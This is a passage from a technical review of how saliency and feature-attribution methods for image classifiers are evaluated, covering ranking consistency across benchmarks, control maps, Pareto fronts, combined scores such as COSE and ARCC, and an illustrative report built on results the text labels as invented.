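Klein and colleagues first tested whether different measures of the same property rank an attribution method similarly. For each method, model and dataset, they checked whether the ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. For images, the faithfulness measures met this criterion in 44 per cent of cases and the stability measures in 40 per cent, averaged over the attribution methods. On ResNet-50, a method's faithfulness ranks had an average standard deviation of 3.35, compared with about 4.0 for random ranks among 14 methods. With only six measures, a failed test is weak evidence of disagreement,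 but the standard deviations also show little consensus.

The three concentration measures agreed in every case, but this is only limited reassurance because all three do not depend on where the cells are. Grad-CAM maps ranked as complex on these measures, although Klein and colleagues judged by eye that the maps were more localised and less noisy than most.

To combine the results, LATEC takes these steps for each kind of input:

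1. For each measure, standardise the scores and take each method's median on every combination of model and dataset.
2. Average these medians over the combinations.
3. Rank the methods on each measure.
4. Report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks over the measures of one property.

Medians and ranks keep extreme scores and incompatible units from dominating. But step 2 averages over models before ranking, so it would put Grad-CAM first in the invented table and hide the reversal on GoogLeNet. The standard deviation in step 4 does not show the reversal either, because it covers only disagreement between measures. Klein and colleagues therefore also compared rankings by dataset and by architecture. They report minimal differences within one kind of input, except that the Grad-CAM family varied between architectures and LRP varied between convolutional networks and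 transformers.

The rankings changed a great deal between kinds of input. The table gives average faithfulness ranks, where 1 is best. Expected Gradients is another name for GradientSHAP.

| Method | Images (17 methods) | Volumes (17 methods) | Point clouds (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
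| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 12.8 | not run |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Average of all methods | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 |

In LATEC, the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, LIME came last on images and first on point clouds. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice, writing that it is consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and stability. Their table supports this for images and volumes, but on point clouds the method ranked about eighth of 14 on both properties. LATEC also has no control maps, so a high rank shows only that a method scored well relative to the others.

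### Studies in which rankings changed

Duan, Li and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024). They ranked eight methods by a deletion test and by a version that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. They used six convolutional networks and four datasets, but tested only 13 of the 24 possible pairs. The part of the study that tests every network on every dataset covers ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19 on food photographs, satellite images and ImageNet.

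The comparison used Spearman's correlation between rankings and counted values above 0.8 as strong. Two of 18 correlations were strong when only the architecture changed, and five of 18 were strong when only the dataset changed. For example, Guided Backpropagation on VGG-19 did very well on ImageNet but ranked third from last on the food dataset. Rankings from the two tests never correlated strongly with each other.

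The threshold is strict, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of eight methods rarely exceeds even 0.7. Many of the correlations that Duan and colleagues did not count as strong may therefore still reflect real agreement, which may explain part of the difference from LATEC. The difference may also arise because LATEC includes methods that are clearly poor on images, such as LIME. These could keep the correlation between rankings high by staying at the bottom, as Integrated Gradients does in the invented table.

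Rankings were almost the same at three checkpoints of one ResNet-18 training run on satellite images, taken after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the training data. These checkpoints share most of what they have learned, so their agreement is not evidence that a ranking will carry over to another network.

Duan and colleagues then combined all 26 test cases into one score per method, called Meta-Rank. They counted how often each method beat each other method and converted the share of wins $P$ into log odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$. They then chose scores whose differences matched these log odds. Input×Gradient came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. The gap of 0.25 means that Input×Gradient would beat Integrated Gradients in about 56 per cent of cases, which is close to chance. The gap between first and last place means that the first method would beat the last in more than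 99 per cent of cases.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) gave earlier evidence that a ranking may not hold across datasets. It tested 14 methods on eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLift that takes more computation, scored better than DeepLift on 60 to 80 per cent of images by most measures. The two were much closer on CIFAR-10, and on the handwritten digits DeepLift scored better on most images by almost every measure.

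Each dataset had only one network, and the networks for small images were also simpler, so the experiment cannot show whether the change came from the images, their size or the architecture. It does show that DeepSHAP's extra computation may bring no benefit in a new setting. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that developers should run their own comparison for each use case, starting with a control map and a small pilot study to select the measures. In the pilot, developers keep measures that rank the methods similarly from image to image and drop redundant ones. A measure can rank methods consistently and still be wrong, so it should first pass a test with control maps.

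### Testing the measures with control maps

A ranking that holds across models may still be wrong if its measure ranks a map made without using the model above real attribution maps. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested 14 measures for this problem. They compared nine real methods with three controls, which they call dummy methods: random scores, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre. They used ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and another ResNet-50 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

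Not every measure should put the control maps last, since a fixed central spot is perfectly stable.

| What the measures test | Ranks the control maps should get | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (6 measures) | All three low | No measure did this on every network and dataset |
| Stability (3) | Spot first; random scores and edges low | Max and average sensitivity did this; the local Lipschitz estimate ranked edges among the best |
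| Concentration (3) | Spot low; no clear expectation for the others | As expected |
| Response to random weights or a different class (2) | Spot and edges low | As expected, but random scores could rank well |

The faithfulness failures matter most, because papers often rely on faithfulness measures to show that a new method is better. On ResNet-50, pixel flipping (another name for the deletion test) and a version that removes whole patches ranked random scores well, possibly because removing random pixels damages every part of the photograph at once, so the network's confidence falls quickly. Another measure, which checks whether confidence rises steadily as more important pixels are added, ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another.

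Stassin and colleagues also varied the value that replaces removed pixels. The rankings of methods under different replacement values had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.85 for the patch version, but sometimes below 0.2 for pixel flipping. Gevaert and colleagues had tested deletion on ImageNet by taking one method at a time and checking whether the same images scored well under two replacement values. They found correlations between 0.75 and 0.87, but these don't show whether the ranking of methods holds, because it can change even when each method scores well on the same images.

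The same distinction affects a result in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024). They compared eight methods on ImageNet and found that, for every method, images with good insertion scores tended to have bad deletion scores, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.72. Differences in how easily the network recognises each photograph could produce this negative correlation on their own, because an easily recognised photograph keeps a high probability in both tests, which counts as good for insertion and bad for deletion. Vandersmissen and Oramas instead conclude that the two tests encode opposite ideas of a good explanation.

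Vandersmissen and Oramas's average scores for ResNet-50 are better evidence that insertion and deletion favour different methods on this network. The correlation between the two tests' rankings of the eight methods is −0.62. Coarse maps such as those from RISE and Grad-CAM did well on insertion, while finer maps such as those from Integrated Gradients did well on deletion. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the Integrated Gradients maps, the insertion score improved from 0.50 to 0.55, but the deletion score worsened from 0.059 to 0.134. If a comparison uses only one of the tests, that choice partly determines whether coarse or fine maps rank higher.

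### A cancer study from 2026

*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (Ma, Madzia-Madzou et al., April 2026) applied LATEC's approach to one medical task. The network uses CT and PET scans to predict the risk that a patient's cancer will return. The study compared 13 methods on 163 test patients with 24 measures: ten of faithfulness, five of stability, three of concentration and six of plausibility, meaning how well a map matches the tumour.

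Integrated Gradients and DeepLift ranked in the top three for faithfulness, concentration and plausibility, but Integrated Gradients came last for stability. Expected Gradients, LATEC's recommended first choice, was the most stable method but came twelfth of 13 for faithfulness, with an average rank of 7.7. DeepSHAP, which had the best faithfulness rank on LATEC's images, came eleventh.

The faithfulness order is uncertain. For 11 of the 13 methods, the ranks from the ten measures had a standard deviation above 3.7, the value for random ranks. The published average ranks also have a mean of 5.9, but complete rankings of 13 methods must average 7 unless tied methods all receive the better rank.

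The plausibility result has a different problem because the network's input already marked the tumour. The input was the average of the CT scan, the PET scan and a filled-in mask of the tumour, and the mask made the tumour brighter. The three methods with the best average plausibility ranks, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and Input×Gradient, all multiply by the input value or its distance from a baseline, so their maps may match the tumour partly because of the mask. Using the input's brightness as a control map would have shown how much of the match came from the input alone.

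The study used only one network and one dataset, so its results can at most support a choice of method for this classifier. Ma and colleagues say that methods should be selected for a specific model and dataset, and they leave other architectures to future work.

### Stability of the model and method together

The ranking of models can also depend on the attribution method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (July 2026) argue that anyone who calls a model's explanations stable should name the method, just as anyone who reports statistical significance should name the test.

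They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. For each network, they made maps before and after fine-tuning, the stage of training that adjusts the deeper layers to the new task. They then measured how much the two maps overlapped, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning. The table also shows the correlation between the two maps, their secondary measure.

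| Network | Overlap, Layer-CAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, Layer-CAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by overlap with Layer-CAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only these two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last with both methods, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. Switching the measure from overlap to correlation has a larger effect, because it reverses the order of all three networks for each method and makes ResNet50V2 the most stable with both. Overlap favours large maps, because two maps that each cover most of the image must overlap, and Elangovan and Ting do not correct for this. A claim about stability should therefore name the measure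 as well as the model and the method.

The experiment also concerns a different kind of stability from the one discussed earlier, because fine-tuning changes the network and a faithful map may have to change too.

Elangovan and Ting accept the objection that different methods measure different things and so can be expected to disagree, but they argue that this is why one method cannot support a general claim. They ask researchers either to test at least two methods with different mathematical foundations or to limit the claim to the method they used. The two methods in their experiment are both related to Grad-CAM, so it meets this standard only weakly.

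The invented table supports the claim that, on ImageNet photographs, at the last 7×7 layer and with a blurred starting image, Grad-CAM had a higher insertion gain than occlusion on VGG19 and ResNet-50 and a lower one on GoogLeNet. It does not support the general claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than occlusion.

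## Reporting trade-offs between properties

Even on one network, the method with the best insertion score may not produce the maps that best overlap the object. The table gives the averages that Myana and colleagues report for ResNet101, leaving out their own method, ERIG, for now. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Insertion | Overlap with the object | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|
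| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 9.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 | 6.59 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.381 | 0.045 | 7.97 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.310 | 0.064 | 6.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 | 10.14 |

No method ranks first in every column, so the best choice depends on how the method will be used. A study can present such results in four forms, each suited to different decisions.

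| Form of report | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Separate scores | Any use, including ones the researchers did not foresee |
| Minimum standard on one property, then ranking on another | A single use with one indispensable requirement |
| Plot of the methods that no other beats | Drawing up a shortlist before the priorities are settled |
| Single combined score | Automatic selection among many methods or settings, with priorities fixed in advance |

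A study should always publish the separate scores, because readers can compute the other three forms from them but cannot recover the separate scores from a ranking or a combined score.

### Minimum standards

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows how requirements differ between users. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a short list without false positives, because changing a feature that doesn't matter achieves nothing. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions can spend longer reading the explanation and can weed out false positives, but a false negative may hide a discovery.

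Suppose a developer requires an insertion score of at least 0.35 and ranks the qualifying methods by overlap. IDGI, Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients qualify, and Integrated Gradients ranks first. Raising the threshold to 0.40 leaves only IDGI, which has the lowest overlap of all five methods. With a threshold of 0.15, all five qualify and SmoothGrad ranks first.

The choice of standard can determine which method wins, so researchers should set it before they see the results and also report the results at nearby values. Control maps are a good starting point. For example, a study could require each method to beat the best control map by a fixed margin. Myana and colleagues report no control maps, so we can't tell from their results whether SmoothGrad's 0.183 is better than a random order would get.

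### Methods that no other beats

One method beats another if it scores at least as well on every property and better on at least one. The methods that no other method beats form the Pareto front. In the table, Integrated Gradients beats both its Guided and Blur variants on insertion and overlap. That leaves three methods on the front: IDGI (insertion 0.492, overlap 0.021), Integrated Gradients (0.395, 0.078) and SmoothGrad (0.183, 0.129).

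The front also shows how much insertion falls as overlap rises. Moving from IDGI to Integrated Gradients lowers insertion by 1.7 points for every point of overlap gained, and moving from Integrated Gradients to SmoothGrad lowers it by 4.2 points per point of overlap.

Adding the noise score puts all five methods on the Pareto front, so the front no longer narrows the choice. Blur Integrated Gradients returns to the front because its noise score is 6.65, compared with 6.59 for Integrated Gradients. The noise score depends on the size of the attributions, and making its attributions 7 per cent smaller would be enough to produce this lead.

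Fronts grow in this way even when the rankings are unrelated. If one sorts five methods by their first property, the method in position $i$ is unbeaten when it has the best second property among the first $i$, which has a probability of $1/i$. The expected size of the front is therefore

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5} \approx 2.3$$

The expected size rises to 3.3 with three unrelated properties and to 4.1 with four. A plot should therefore show only the two properties that matter most for the decision, and the rest should go in the table.

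Which methods are on the front also depends on how researchers measure each property. Myana and colleagues' second test of faithfulness restores pixels to a blurred photograph and relates the network's accuracy to the amount of information in the image. On this test, Integrated Gradients scores 0.684 and IDGI scores 0.657. With these scores, Integrated Gradients beats IDGI on both faithfulness and overlap, and only Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad remain on the front.

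The front for insertion and overlap also changes between networks. On EfficientNet, all five methods are on the front. On MobileNetV4, Guided Integrated Gradients beats IDGI, and on DeiT3, Blur Integrated Gradients beats SmoothGrad. None of the five methods is on the front for all six networks.

### Adding the authors' own method

ERIG scores 0.489 for insertion, 0.162 for overlap and 16.81 for noise on ResNet101. It beats every method except IDGI, so the front for all three properties shrinks from five methods to two. IDGI remains only because its insertion score is 0.003 higher. Myana and colleagues report that the leading methods' scores on individual images overlap substantially, so a paired comparison would be needed to tell whether IDGI's lead is real.

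On four of the other five networks, ERIG is the only method on the front for insertion and overlap. On DeiT3, it shares the front with IDGI, which scores 0.002 better on insertion. ERIG's advantage is less consistent on photographs of cats and dogs, where it is the only method on the front for three of five networks.

The comparison gave ERIG one advantage, because Myana and colleagues tuned its temperature but ran the other methods with standard settings. They tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000, reported results for three of the six networks, including ResNet101, and chose 3. A study that introduces a method should therefore show the front both with and without that method, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

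Myana and colleagues tested a version of ERIG whose temperature falls along the path and another that gives each weight the sign of its gradient, so that contributions with opposite signs cancel.

| Version of ERIG on ResNet101 | Insertion | Overlap | Noise score | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant temperature | 0.489 | 0.162 | 16.81 | 0.327 |
| Falling temperature | 0.535 | 0.042 | 19.77 | 0.673 |
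| Signed weights | 0.311 | 0.251 | 10.99 | 0.700 |

With these versions included, the front for insertion, overlap and noise contains only versions of ERIG, because the falling-temperature version beats IDGI on all three properties. But IDGI has a far better deletion score, 0.321 against 0.673 for the falling-temperature version. If deletion replaces insertion, IDGI returns to the front, and the falling-temperature version stays on it only because of its noise score.

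The signed version shows why overlap and faithfulness can conflict. Myana and colleagues suggest that pixels on the object tend to push the output in a consistent direction along the path, while the effect of background pixels fluctuates. The fluctuating effects then cancel, which clears the background and improves overlap but also removes pixels that the network responds to.

### Combined scores and COSE

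The rule used to combine scores for different properties can reverse the ranking of methods. For two scores $a$ and $b$, the ordinary mean is $(a+b)/2$ and the harmonic mean is $2ab/(a+b)$, which stays close to the lower score. In the first table, the ordinary mean of insertion and overlap ranks IDGI first (0.257) and SmoothGrad last (0.156), while the harmonic mean ranks SmoothGrad first (0.151) and IDGI last (0.041).

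Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, use the harmonic mean to balance two requirements. Consistency is the average structural similarity of a method's maps when a change to the image leaves the prediction the same. For flips, rotations and shifts, they undo the movement before comparing the maps. Sensitivity is the average of 1 minus the similarity when the prediction changes, either because the image changed or because the map comes from an earlier stage of training. Then

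$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}} \times 100\%$$

A fixed central spot is perfectly consistent when only the colours change, but it has no sensitivity to changes in colour or model. Its COSE on those changes is 0, so COSE is a clear improvement over measuring stability alone.

Different combinations of consistency and sensitivity can give the same COSE score. A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5 has a COSE of 64 per cent, and so does a method with a consistency of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.9. The first method's maps have an average similarity of 0.9 when the prediction stays the same and 0.5 when it changes. For the second method, these averages are 0.5 and 0.1, so its maps change considerably even when the prediction doesn't.

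The COSE scale also needs a reference point, because a method can score 50 per cent even if its maps have the same average similarity whether or not the prediction changes. If that similarity is $s$, the method's consistency is $s$, its sensitivity is $1-s$, and its COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which reaches 50 per cent at $s = 0.5$. An edge detector might score higher, because changes large enough to alter the prediction may also alter the edges more.

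Daroya and colleagues compared seven methods on eight networks and five datasets. Grad-CAM had the highest COSE in 26 of the 40 settings, but its overall average was only slightly higher than that of Blur Integrated Gradients, at 64.7 per cent compared with 63.2 per cent. On CUB200, a set of photographs of similar bird species, Grad-CAM scored 44.0 per cent with ResNet50 and ranked sixth of the seven methods.

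Daroya and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's difficulty on CUB200 to the broad areas it highlights. However, Grad-CAM came first on the same dataset with the transformer ViT-B/16, at 64.8 per cent, so coarse maps and similar species don't fully explain the difficulty. They also examine consistency and sensitivity separately. For the Grad-CAM family, convolutional networks were slightly more consistent, while transformers were generally more sensitive and had the higher COSE.

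### ADCC and a map that fools it

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) introduced Average DCC, or ADCC, so that researchers could compare methods directly by one value. It has three components:

1. Average drop ($AD$): multiply the photograph by the map and record the fall in confidence as a share of the original confidence.
2. Coherency ($Coh$): make a new map from the masked photograph and correlate it with the original map.
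3. Complexity ($Com$): scale the map to run from 0 to 1 and take its average score.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency and the complements of the other two:

$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{Coh} + \dfrac{1}{1 - Com} + \dfrac{1}{1 - AD}}$$

ADCC's complexity component penalizes a map of all ones, which average drop alone would reward. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) argues that ADCC still has the weaknesses of its components. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) nonetheless uses it as a main measure, with coherency rescaled to between 0 and 1.

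*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) tested ADCC with three maps that ignore the model. One had random scores, and another was 1 everywhere except for a single 0. The third, HalfCAM, was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real attribution methods.

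HalfCAM scores well on ADCC because multiplying a photograph by 0.5 only darkens it, and the network can still recognise the object. Suppose the confidence falls by a tenth. The complexity is 0.5, and the coherency is 1 because the map never changes, so ADCC is 0.73. A real map with a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.3 and a confidence drop of 0.3 would score only slightly more, at 0.76.

To fix this, Domeniconi and colleagues propose ARCC, which replaces $1 - AD$ with ROAD (Remove And Debias). ROAD removes 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the pixels, once starting with the lowest-scoring pixels and once with the highest, and fills the gaps by blending them with their surroundings. ROAD is the average difference in confidence between the two orders. Nearly all of HalfCAM's pixels are tied, so with random tie-breaking both orders are essentially random and ROAD is close to 0. With a ROAD score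 of 0.02, HalfCAM's ARCC would be 0.06. In the experiment, all three control maps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

Domeniconi and colleagues also compared the measures on artificial images of small shapes over busy backgrounds. The backgrounds did not help identify the shapes, and the networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy, so they treated the whole shape as the correct map. ARCC correlated best with similarity to that map. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC did no better than ROAD alone. The results may differ because the first dataset contained many very small shapes, which favour a measure that rewards small maps. A network might also recognise a triangle from one corner, in which case the whole shape is not the correct map.

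ARCC's complexity component can raise the score of a distorted map. In the earlier husky example, the patch scores of 8, 4, 3 and 1 match the patches' effects. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, these scores have a complexity of 0.43. Cubing them before scaling exaggerates the top patch but lowers the complexity to 0.29. ROAD stays the same because the order of the patches does not change. If ROAD is 0.6 and coherency is 0.9 for both maps, ARCC is 0.66 for the original map and 0.72 for the less accurate, cubed one.

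Combined scores can also hide large differences between networks. Among ten standard methods, DeepLift had the highest ARCC on VGG11 (0.54) and the lowest on Swin-Tiny (0.07). ARCC alone doesn't show which of its three components accounts for the difference.

### Reporting a curve

Most methods have a setting that trades detail for smoothness, so a single score describes only one of the maps a method can produce. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats smoothing as replacing the network with a smoother substitute, which makes the maps simpler but less faithful. It measures complexity by expected frequency, an average of how rapidly a function varies, and loss of faithfulness by the difference in expected frequency between the network and the substitute. This difference is a limited test of faithfulness, because two functions can vary equally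 rapidly but respond to different pixels.

The rippled function from the discussion of noise, $f(x) = x + \frac{1}{50}\sin(50x)$, illustrates how a sweep can help. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves a fraction $e^{-(50\sigma)^2/2}$ of the ripple in the gradient. The table compares the smoothed gradient with the true slope of $f$ over a tiny change in $x$ and over a change of 0.5.

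| $\sigma$ | Ripple remaining | Largest error, tiny change | Largest error, change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

A report should state the size of the changes its faithfulness test makes, because the trade-off between ripple and faithfulness depends on it. With tiny changes, every reduction in ripple makes the map less faithful, but with a change of 0.5, smoothing reduces ripple and improves faithfulness.

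To compare real methods, researchers can measure each one's faithfulness and complexity at several smoothing settings and join the points into a curve. Suppose method $a$ has an insertion gain of 0.20 and a standardised noise score of 0.5, while method $b$ has 0.16 and 0.9, where a higher score means less noise. These single points suggest a trade-off. If method $a$ reaches a gain of 0.18 at a noise score of 0.9 with more smoothing, it is better than method $b$ at that level of noise. If the two curves cross, the choice depends on how much noise the user can accept.

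A sweep can also show where a trade-off begins. In Myana and colleagues' temperature sweep, raising ERIG's temperature to about 3 improved faithfulness, overlap and stability as well as the noise score. Above that, noise continued to fall, but faithfulness and overlap worsened.

### A model report

The report below uses invented results for the photographs in the hypothetical study. It includes both a table of separate scores and a minimum standard, because the study is meant to inform a single decision.

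We compared four methods for developers who check whether a photograph classifier relies on something outside the object. Before running them, we decided to require an insertion gain at least 0.05 above the best control map on every network, and to rank the methods that passed by their Focus scores on mosaics. Integrated Gradients failed this requirement on all three networks. Among the other methods, Grad-CAM ranked first on VGG19 and ResNet-50, but occlusion ranked first on GoogLeNet, where it also had a higher insertion gain than Grad-CAM. We recommend Grad-CAM for VGG19 and ResNet-50, occlusion for GoogLeNet, and testing both on any other network. Grad-CAM and occlusion maps had a rank correlation of 0.55 for the same photograph and 0.15 for different photographs. All results are for ImageNet photographs at the last 7×7 layer, with a blurred baseline. A black baseline gave the same first-ranked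 method on each network.

The table gives averages over the three networks, with the lowest and highest network values in brackets. A higher standardised noise score means less noise.

| Map | Insertion gain | Focus score | Concentration (Gini index) | Compactness (contiguity) | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 (0.22–0.30) | 0.83 (0.78–0.86) | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.25 (0.23–0.27) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
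| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.19 (0.18–0.20) | 0.74 (0.72–0.76) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 (0.10–0.13) | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.1 |
| Fixed centre (control) | 0.09 (0.08–0.10) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| Edge detector (control) | 0.05 (0.03–0.06) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Brightness (control) | 0.02 (0.00–0.04) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
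| Random scores (control) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.0 |
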